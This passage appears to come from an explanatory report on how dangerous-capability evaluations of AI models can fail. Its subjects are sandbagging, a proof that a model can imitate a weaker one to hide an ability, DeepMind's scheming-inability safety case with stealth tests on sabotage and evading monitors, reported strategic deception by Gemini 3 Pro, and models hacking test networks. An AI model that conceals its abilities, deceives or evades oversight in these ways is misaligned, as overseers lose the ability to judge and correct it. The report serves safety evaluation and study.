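All these calculations assume independent attempts. If the 50 failures came from five runs on each of ten tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, the testers have only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to 26%. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of even 0.1, the prompts provide about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has made one independent attempt, and a second would require someone to start again from the beginning.

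Published results do not always make the count clear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, but the card omits the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

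Even independent attempts are informative only about the kind of task they sample. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) distinguish claims about an average from claims about every case. Random samples can support a claim about a model's average performance on a known mix of tasks, however the model works internally. For claims about every case, they prove that even with fairly simple logical circuits, no feasible number of tests can reliably tell a perfect circuit from one whose errors all fall in a small untested region.

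Their proof concerns claims that a system always succeeds, but claims that it always fails have the same weakness. Suppose a model can exploit exactly one of 1,000 types of software flaw. If testers choose 50 types at random, they have a 95% chance of missing that one, and repeating the same 50 tests a hundred times will not reduce that chance.

### Errors that more attempts cannot remove

Medical researchers distinguish between studying too few patients to see a side effect and not looking for it properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any report of "zero events" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their methods were. A trial that never asks about headaches will record none, however many patients it has. Similarly, a poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model fail every time.

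Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let *d* be the chance that the tests miss the ability if it is there. A model that fails every test is either capable and missed, which has probability *qd*, or not capable, which has probability 1 − *q*. The chance that it is capable after all is therefore

*qd* / (*qd* + 1 − *q*)

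If *q* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, which are illustrative values and not estimates for any real model, then 300 of 1,000 models would have the ability and the tests would miss it in 60 of them. The other 700 would fail because they lack it. So 60 of the 760 models that failed, or about 8%, would have the ability. If *d* were 0.5, the figure would be about 18%.

Extra attempts reduce *d* only up to a point. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test set-up hides the ability completely, and that otherwise a capable model succeeds on 10% of attempts. The next table, also illustrative, compares this with a set-up that certainly works.

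| Failures in a row | Chance of ability if the set-up certainly works | Chance of ability if the set-up may hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 13% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 7.9% |

After 50 failures, testers who ignored the possibility of a flawed set-up would be overconfident by a factor of more than 30. The next 950 failures would barely change the correct estimate, so the money would be better spent on a different kind of test.

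People will disagree about *q*, and choosing a starting assumption that seems neutral may not avoid the argument. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such assumptions can give conflicting estimates. After 50 failures, for example, two standard ones put the chance of success on the next attempt at 1.9% and 1.0%. The paper advises that "It is better to be candid than conservative", because cautious bounds can mislead when people use them in later decisions. The sum of the upper bounds for 20 separate tasks, for instance, will probably be far higher than the real risk.

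Testers can measure part of *d* by running the same tests on a model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. If the tests often miss the ability in the control, a failure by the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. A positive control can still make *d* look too small if the new model recognises the test and holds back while the control does not.

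### A model that imitates a weaker one

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no behavioural test can distinguish the extreme case of holding back from inability. The argument starts from which inputs a model can tell apart. As an analogy, an examiner might show people a red card and a green card and ask them to name the colours. Someone who cannot tell red from green has to give both cards the same name, so one answer will be wrong however hard they try, but someone with normal sight can also give both cards the same name on purpose.

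Mahran's result on concealment generalises the second case. If model B draws every distinction that a weaker model C draws, B can work out which inputs look alike to C and give the reply that C would give. If B does this, its replies match C's on every input, so no examiner can distinguish the two by their replies. In the formula above, *d* is 1 for such a model, and the chance that it has the ability stays at *q* after any number of failures. Mahran concludes that a safety case that relies only on a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperates.

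The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could produce one. B would need to know how C behaves, including which mistakes it makes, and reproduce that behavior every time. Examiners might detect an imperfect imitation, but only if they know how an honest weak model behaves. The result also does not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and Mahran counts the fine-tuned model as a different model. The result is therefore consistent with the experiments in which fine-tuning recovered abilities that researchers had hidden behind a password.

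## How did Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme hold up?

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an argument that the company's models were incapable of scheming, meaning knowingly and secretly working towards a goal that their developers did not intend. Scheming is difficult to rule out this way, because a model that was good at it would have a reason to hide its ability. The argument is still worth following in full because DeepMind published the tests, the results and a rule for when the argument would stop applying, and outsiders later spent three months looking for flaws in it.

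In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that a misaligned model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is stealth, which means working out how people oversee the model and acting without their noticing. The second is situational awareness, which means discovering facts about itself and its setting and using them. They thought a model would need only basic situational awareness, but as much stealth as the top 5% of people.

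Google DeepMind argues that scheming requires situational awareness because a model that knows nothing about its circumstances can't choose a plan that would work in them. It bases the high level of stealth required on a comparison with employees. Companies already check on their staff through measures such as code review and security monitoring, which have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company or taking it over. If a developer oversees its AI at least as closely, and the AI resembles a person in the ways that matter, then only a model as stealthy as those people could get away with sabotage or a takeover.

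If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it by scheming, so the argument has two chances to be right. Those chances are not fully independent, because a poor prompt or a model that deliberately underperformed could invalidate both sets of results.

### The tests

Phuong and colleagues told the models to scheme and measured how well they did it. They did not test whether any model was inclined to scheme. In each of the five stealth tests, the model had an official task and a secret one, under some form of oversight. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, with people who tried the same tests.

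| Secret task | Number of people | People's result | Gemini 2.5 Pro's result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a user miss a meeting | 5 | 76 points out of 100 | 18 points | No |
| Steer someone towards the weaker job applicant | 34 | 32% success | 43% success | Yes |
| Break customer service rules to work faster | 5 | Slightly above most models | 39% of the maximum score | No |
| Email forbidden information, with a check on every message | 18 | 56% success | 16% success | No |
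| Email forbidden information, with a check on some messages | 7 | Slightly below Gemini | 35% success | Yes |

The argument is about the top 5% of people, but a group of five is too small to show what the top 5% can do. Phuong and colleagues therefore based the pass mark on the average score of the better half of the people who tried each test. This bar is lower, so failing it is stronger evidence that a model lacks exceptional stealth. However, the better half of five people is two or three people, whose average could easily be far from that of a larger group. On the customer service test, people did worse than expected, perhaps because the task was long and they put less effort into it than the models did.

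The job applicant test produced the biggest surprise. Volunteers nearly always chose the better applicant when they had no assistant or an honest one, but they chose the wrong one in 35% to 56% of sessions when the assistant was secretly working against them. Gemini did at least as well in this role as human researchers, though the difference could be chance. Gemini's speed seems to be one reason. The researchers typed slowly, so the volunteers relied on them less, and when the testers delayed Gemini's replies, its rate of undetected success fell by eight percentage points. Gemini's speed makes the comparison with people less fair, but a model in real use would have the same advantage.

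In the eleven situational awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a simulated computer, and something about its own set-up stops it from finishing a task, such as a setting that limits the length of its answers or disables a tool it needs. Nobody tells the model about the obstacle, so it has to notice it and deal with it. The model passes a test if it succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts. Models normally made 50 attempts, which is plenty to judge whether they reach that pass mark.

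Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, did best, passing three of the eleven tests. All seven models failed four of the tests on every attempt. Phuong and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a severe risk from scheming.

However, success rates rose dramatically when the testers told the models about the relevant settings. Phuong and colleagues took this to confirm that the models lacked awareness, not the skill to act on it. That seems right, but it also means that a user, a manual or the model's own saved notes could provide the missing information in a sentence or two.

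Longer reasoning helped too. On a test that involved access to a file, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 22% of attempts and Deep Think in 78%. On the missed-meeting test, the score rose from 18 points to 65, close to the 76 that people scored. Deep Think's results may have been added to the paper late, because the text still describes the models as far behind people on that test. The text also lists only two stealth tests that any model passed, but the results table shows Deep Think passing a third, the customer service test, though no single model passed more than two.

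### A rule for giving up the argument

Phuong and colleagues said in advance what would make them abandon the argument. The argument applies to a tested model and its immediate successors until a model passes about 80% of the tests in each set, which means at least four of the five stealth tests and at least nine of the eleven situational awareness tests. They hold that scheming requires both abilities, so a model that passed every stealth test but only eight situational awareness tests would still count as unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

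Google DeepMind admitted that its exact thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, and checked whether different ones would have mattered. With a pass mark of 10% instead of 20%, the best model would have passed four situational awareness tests instead of three. The models of early 2025 were so far below the limits that no reasonable choice of thresholds would have changed the conclusion.

It is less clear that the argument should have covered immediate successors. Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro belong to the same generation, but their scores on some tests differed by more than 40 points. Phuong and colleagues expected models to get better at situational awareness soon.

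They also acknowledged that their safety case relied on a simple argument and a small amount of evidence, that the comparison between AI and employees might be misleading, and that they had taken no precautions against sandbagging. They had adjusted only the prompts, and only for the Gemini models, then reused the best prompts for the other models. The standard inability argument requires a model to fail even after fine-tuning, so by that standard theirs was incomplete from the start.

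### What outside reviewers found

In April 2026, a team of six published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each member had spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which accepts a claim only when no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

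The reviewers first read the paper separately to avoid influencing one another. They then drew up their own list of ways an AI system inside Google could cause severe harm, looked for counterexamples, weighed the test results and wrote three opposing arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

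Barrett and colleagues first had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind's paper doesn't define "severe harm", so they defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether the claim covered a model on its own or a model with tools and a long-term memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or across a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Gmail and Android. The difference matters a great deal because a model that cannot do much damage in a research team might do a lot with access to software that billions of people use.

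Their most important criticism was of the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They found that it rested on little more than the comparison with employees, without case studies or worked examples. They also offered two counterexamples in which one bad software change got past ordinary checks without any stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

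CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of what the reviewers counted as severe. Both were accidents, so they show that a harmful change can get through, but not that somebody could reliably plan one. Companies install enormous numbers of updates and very few cause disasters, so a saboteur would need some idea of which mistakes the checks would miss. Still, a saboteur could pass off a deliberate fault as an accident, and might need to succeed only once. DeepMind's premise looks too strong as stated.

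The argument could still hold without this premise. If severe harm requires situational awareness but not stealth, a model without situational awareness still cannot cause it by scheming, and the best model had passed only three of the eleven situational awareness tests. But the argument would then rest on situational awareness alone, and Barrett and colleagues doubted that part too. They thought the papers DeepMind cited showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

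Two of the reviewers weighed the test results in terms of likelihood ratios, but gave their verdicts in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. For situational awareness, they also found moderate support for the claim about the tests and weak support for the claim about real use.

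The support is only "weak" for several reasons. The situational awareness tests cover a narrow range of behaviour. The five stealth tests overlap (two of them use nearly the same email task), so they provide less evidence than five independent tests would. DeepMind could not rule out sandbagging, and a model in real use may have tools or accumulated information that the tested version lacked. The results still give DeepMind's claim some support, and the reviewers did not find that they counted against it.

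Two of their opposing arguments were about problems that no test score could fix. The first was that the comparison with employees may fail because AI systems work faster and at larger scale than people, may all make the same mistake at once, and can produce more than anyone has time to check. Human overseers also get tired and learn to trust automation too much. The second, much like the objection by Feakins and colleagues, was that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and manages it.

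### How fair was the review?

Barrett and colleagues judged the argument by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, although they could not establish that DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. If it was a research exercise, one would expect it to leave out much of what they found missing, such as a full analysis of hazards. Their standard may also be too high for any inability argument to meet. They doubt that tests of a system's behaviour can ever be enough on their own when so much is at stake, and that objection would apply equally to much better tests.

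DeepMind also designed the tests cautiously. It explicitly told the models to scheme, so a lack of inclination could not explain their failures. A real developer could read the models' written reasoning, but the automatic monitors in the tests could not, which made the tests easier to pass. The tasks were also meant to be easier than real sabotage, so that a model able to cause real harm should pass them.

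The work's openness also counts in its favour. Anyone can run the tests, see which premises the conclusion depends on and check whether a later model has passed the limit. The reviewers called the argument unusually explicit for a public safety justification, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. Many of their objections developed doubts DeepMind had already listed. The reviewers also worried that publishing criticism might discourage other developers from sharing their safety cases, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

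### Gemini 3 Pro

By the time the review appeared, Google had applied the tests to a newer model, an early version of Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, the model passed three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The argument still held by its own rule six months after it was published.

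One of the five stealth tests was missing, probably the one about job applicants, because that test needs human volunteers. If so, its absence made the argument harder to overturn. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed that test, and a model that passed it again would need only three of the other four to reach 80%, whereas without it a model would have to pass all four.

Gemini 3 Pro was generally stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did no better on the stealth tests and much worse on the email task in which some messages were checked. Outside testers found that it was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it didn't consistently succeed at complicated sabotage. These were different tests, so the results don't contradict each other. But when a stronger model does worse on a test, the test may be measuring something besides ability, such as how well the prompts suit that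 model.

It is unclear how much weight Google put on the results. Google DeepMind described the stealth and situational awareness tests as exploratory and had set no rule for what level of risk the results would make acceptable. Its more developed approach to misalignment used tests of how well a model could do AI research. Yet the argument did affect at least one conclusion. Outside testers had reported that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

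That conclusion also depended on the assumption that getting around basic oversight takes exceptional stealth. At the time, Google's safety policy set its first warning level at enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", while the tests were designed to detect the stealth of the top 5% of people. The CrowdStrike example calls the assumption into question. If it is wrong, a model could fail the tests and still be above the policy's warning level.

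### A new level in Google's policy

On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the external review, Google changed the policy. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of capability threshold. Critical levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm, and the new tracked levels mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan explain that tracked levels should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner (*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, updated in April 2026).

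One of these levels is Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This matches, almost word for word, the definition of the old first warning level, which Google had classed as critical. Google now associated the same abilities with a less serious kind of harm.

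It is debatable whether this made the policy stricter. A model at a critical level needs a safety case before release, while a model at a tracked level needs only an assessment of the remaining risk. The framework also sets early-warning thresholds for critical levels but not for tracked ones, so the stealth level has no formal safety margin below it. But the old level was exploratory and had no rule for accepting the risk, and the new one has such a rule. Google must now periodically reassess a model at this level, including its riskier uses inside the company, and add safeguards such as monitoring its written reasoning if the risk is too high.

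Once a model could scheme, Google DeepMind planned to argue from safeguards or propensities instead of inability. Under its rule for accepting the risk, it can conclude that its safeguards are good enough, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm. It still uses the inability argument for a model that reaches no tracked or critical level, which it deems acceptable on the grounds that the model should lack the abilities to contribute much to serious harm.

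Google DeepMind now ties severe harm from misalignment to a different ability, doing AI research. A model reaches one critical level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. It reaches another if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. Flynn and colleagues had described a move in this direction in September 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the external review cannot have prompted the change.

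### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, has a long section on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It assesses the model against both the tracked and the critical levels. It also includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks, with its own list of key assumptions, and an alignment assessment that looks at cheating and at whether the model oversteps its instructions. Elsewhere, the report covers monitoring and prevention under the heading "AI Control". Google's public reasoning now includes all the main alternatives to arguing from inability.

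Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The first finding is in a sense a new claim about what the model cannot do, but it draws on a different kind of evidence. Google DeepMind says outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to get dangerous abilities out of a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to use AI for AI research. The company can therefore look at its own rate of progress as well as test scores.

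Observing whether a model has sped up research avoids much of the problem of choosing proxy tasks and of testers not trying hard enough. But Google can only observe a speedup after it has happened, and by then the model may have been working inside the company for months.

### How long did the argument last?

The argument applied for at least six months, from May to November 2025. After eleven months, Google had written rules for models too capable for the argument to cover. After seventeen, it was publishing assessments of alignment and oversight alongside its capability assessments. Six months is a reasonable duration for a safety case that was meant to cover only the tested models and their immediate successors, and Google DeepMind had not expected it to last long.

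The weakest part of DeepMind's argument was its premise about how much stealth severe harm requires. DeepMind's rule for abandoning the argument only counts how many tests a model passes, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores were nowhere near the limit. The rule could not detect whether severe harm needed much less stealth than DeepMind supposed. The reviewers found the problem by looking at how harm had happened in the past, which they could have done before anyone ran a test.

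## What became of findings that models were below danger thresholds?

Google rewrote its policy on scheming while its models' published test scores were still far below its limit. In biology, hacking and AI research, models reached developers' thresholds, or came so close that the developers could no longer tell whether the models had crossed them.

A finding that a model is below a danger threshold may be wrong when made, because the testers missed an ability the model already had. It may also be correct but soon out of date, because a stronger model replaces the one tested. Better testing helps with the first problem but does little for the second unless it also helps predict what the next model will be able to do.

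At the start of 2025, a finding that a model was below danger thresholds was still the usual argument for releasing it. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said that developers implicitly relied on low test scores to justify safety. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction came true for biology within months, but took longer to come true for hacking and AI research.

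### Biological weapons

The first studies found that chatbots gave people little help with biological attacks. In January 2024, OpenAI published an experiment in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance. Each comparison had only 25 people on each side, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. RAND reported in the same month that a chatbot made no significant difference to how workable people's plans for an attack were. There is no good evidence that these findings were wrong about the models of the time.

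Findings that models were below danger thresholds soon looked unlikely to last. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its test of correcting mistakes in laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% for human experts with internet access. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, and the same month Anthropic said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need stronger safeguards.

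That next model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's policy grades safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It requires filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against model theft.

Anthropic ran ten kinds of test on Opus 4, including questions about virology, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and a trial of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. In that trial, people who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

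OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability claims only that its tests did not show the capability was absent. The model may still lack it, so it is hard to say afterwards whether anyone was wrong. If Opus 4 did lack the capability, Anthropic's only mistake was to install its safeguards a little early.

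By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could give such help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it was no longer acting only out of caution. It took 16 months to go from the first experiments to Anthropic being unable to rule out such help, and at most 16 more for it to conclude that a model could provide it. The tests gave about three months' notice of the first change. The second change mattered less because the safeguards were already supposed to be in place.

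A developer that stops claiming its model is too weak to be dangerous has to rely on its safeguards instead, and it can be mistaken about those too. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

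In October 2026, Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with its critical level for chemical and biological weapons and with the new tracked level, and outside testers also examined the model. Google separately assessed how well its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse resisted attempts to get around them. It did the same for hacking but not for harmful manipulation, the third kind of misuse it assessed. This suggests that Google relies on the model's limited ability more for manipulation than for weapons or hacking.

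### Hacking

The best public record of AI models gaining an ability they had lacked comes from AISI, the British government institute. AISI tests whether a model can work its way through a simulated company network and take full control of it, and has built a harder test each time models caught up.

| Reported | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
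| April 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

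Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the network was weakly defended, no security team was working against the model, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, which put the finding for those systems at the "cannot rule out" stage.

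AISI also cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the same model got through Cooling Tower a month later. The April finding was right about the version AISI had tested, but by the middle of May it would have been wrong as a claim about Mythos in general.

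There had been some warning of the April result. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview. The completion rate jumped from zero to 30%, but the step counts showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. AISI had also shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking ability takes to double, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to gentic.news. That change means ability grows almost sixfold in a year rather than almost threefold. Even the faster rate was too slow, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were so far above the earlier trend that reliable forecasting had become uncertain.

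AISI then built harder networks with advice from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

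In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models beat the network in every completed run, without human help. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a model that beat the network only half the time would win all twelve runs in about one test in 4,000. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

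The test conditions still limit what we can conclude from the result. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that the public versions of the models have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. So the models can take over a hardened network that nobody is defending. AISI had already raised the question in April of whether they could do it against active defenders, and it remains open.

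GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, failed on Zero Energy every time. Since AISI tested it on the same network as its successors, this looks like a finding that was correct but soon out of date. Little in Sol's results suggested what was coming. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found. Someone who extended the trend from GPT-5.5 to Sol would have expected the next model to be only a little better.

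GPT-6 Astra was a lot better than Sol, but the jump looks less sudden in Irregular's other tests than in AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level, and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. On a test of end-to-end attacks, it rose from 27% to 59%. Sol failed most of the time, but it was much closer to success than its record on Zero Energy suggests. Counting only complete takeovers of a network gives a developer a clear threshold, but little idea of how close the next model is to crossing it.

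In early August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. A few days later, it offered vetted defenders a version of Sol that refused fewer security questions, to help companies prepare for attacks by AI (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, "without a person guiding each step".

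OpenAI's own tests gave it about a month's notice before release, which it used to strengthen its safeguards. AISI's report came out three months after the release, when GPT-6.2 Astra was also available. The report confirmed OpenAI's rating but was too late to serve as a warning about either model.

### AI research

The third threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. It is hard to test for because it depends on how fast a whole company makes progress, and a model can speed that up a lot without being able to do any one researcher's job. In 2025, Anthropic decided from internal evidence that Claude Opus 4 did not cross its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. METR had access to that evidence when it reviewed a later Anthropic report on sabotage.

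In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced the researchers.

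METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. The finding therefore seems to have been right when it was made, but Anthropic had not shown that it was.

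The next risk report, in August 2026, involved a much closer judgment. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. The company said it had not reached this point, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had an internal model that seemed stronger than Mythos and did not plan to release it, so outsiders could not run their own tests on it.

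The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic let METR read a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

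METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". So the August finding may have been wrong when it was made, though it is hard to be sure because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's clearer fault was to give the public a firmer answer than it had written down privately, and so understate the acceleration.

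METR made its own estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

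METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the threshold is meant to count only the part that AI causes, Anthropic would be below it. On the central figures, 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But AI was already helping a little during METR's earlier comparison period, which would make the true factor higher. Careful readers could therefore use the same data to place Anthropic on either side of its threshold.

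Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company either observes a doubling or expects one. In an amended stock market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said its judgement was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic therefore had to act as if the threshold had been reached, but it did not have to say that its August finding had been wrong or wait for a measurement that might never be precise enough.

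A forecast is also the only way to get much warning here. The models were in use by mid-July, and the public learned in November that they might already have crossed the threshold. Even then, outsiders could not check the reasoning, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He adds that, on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully takes over its own improvement could be less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong.

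### Findings that still hold

Some below-threshold findings have lasted. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's early-warning threshold for helping people with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. The alert was a real warning, but it did not indicate how soon a model would reach the critical level.

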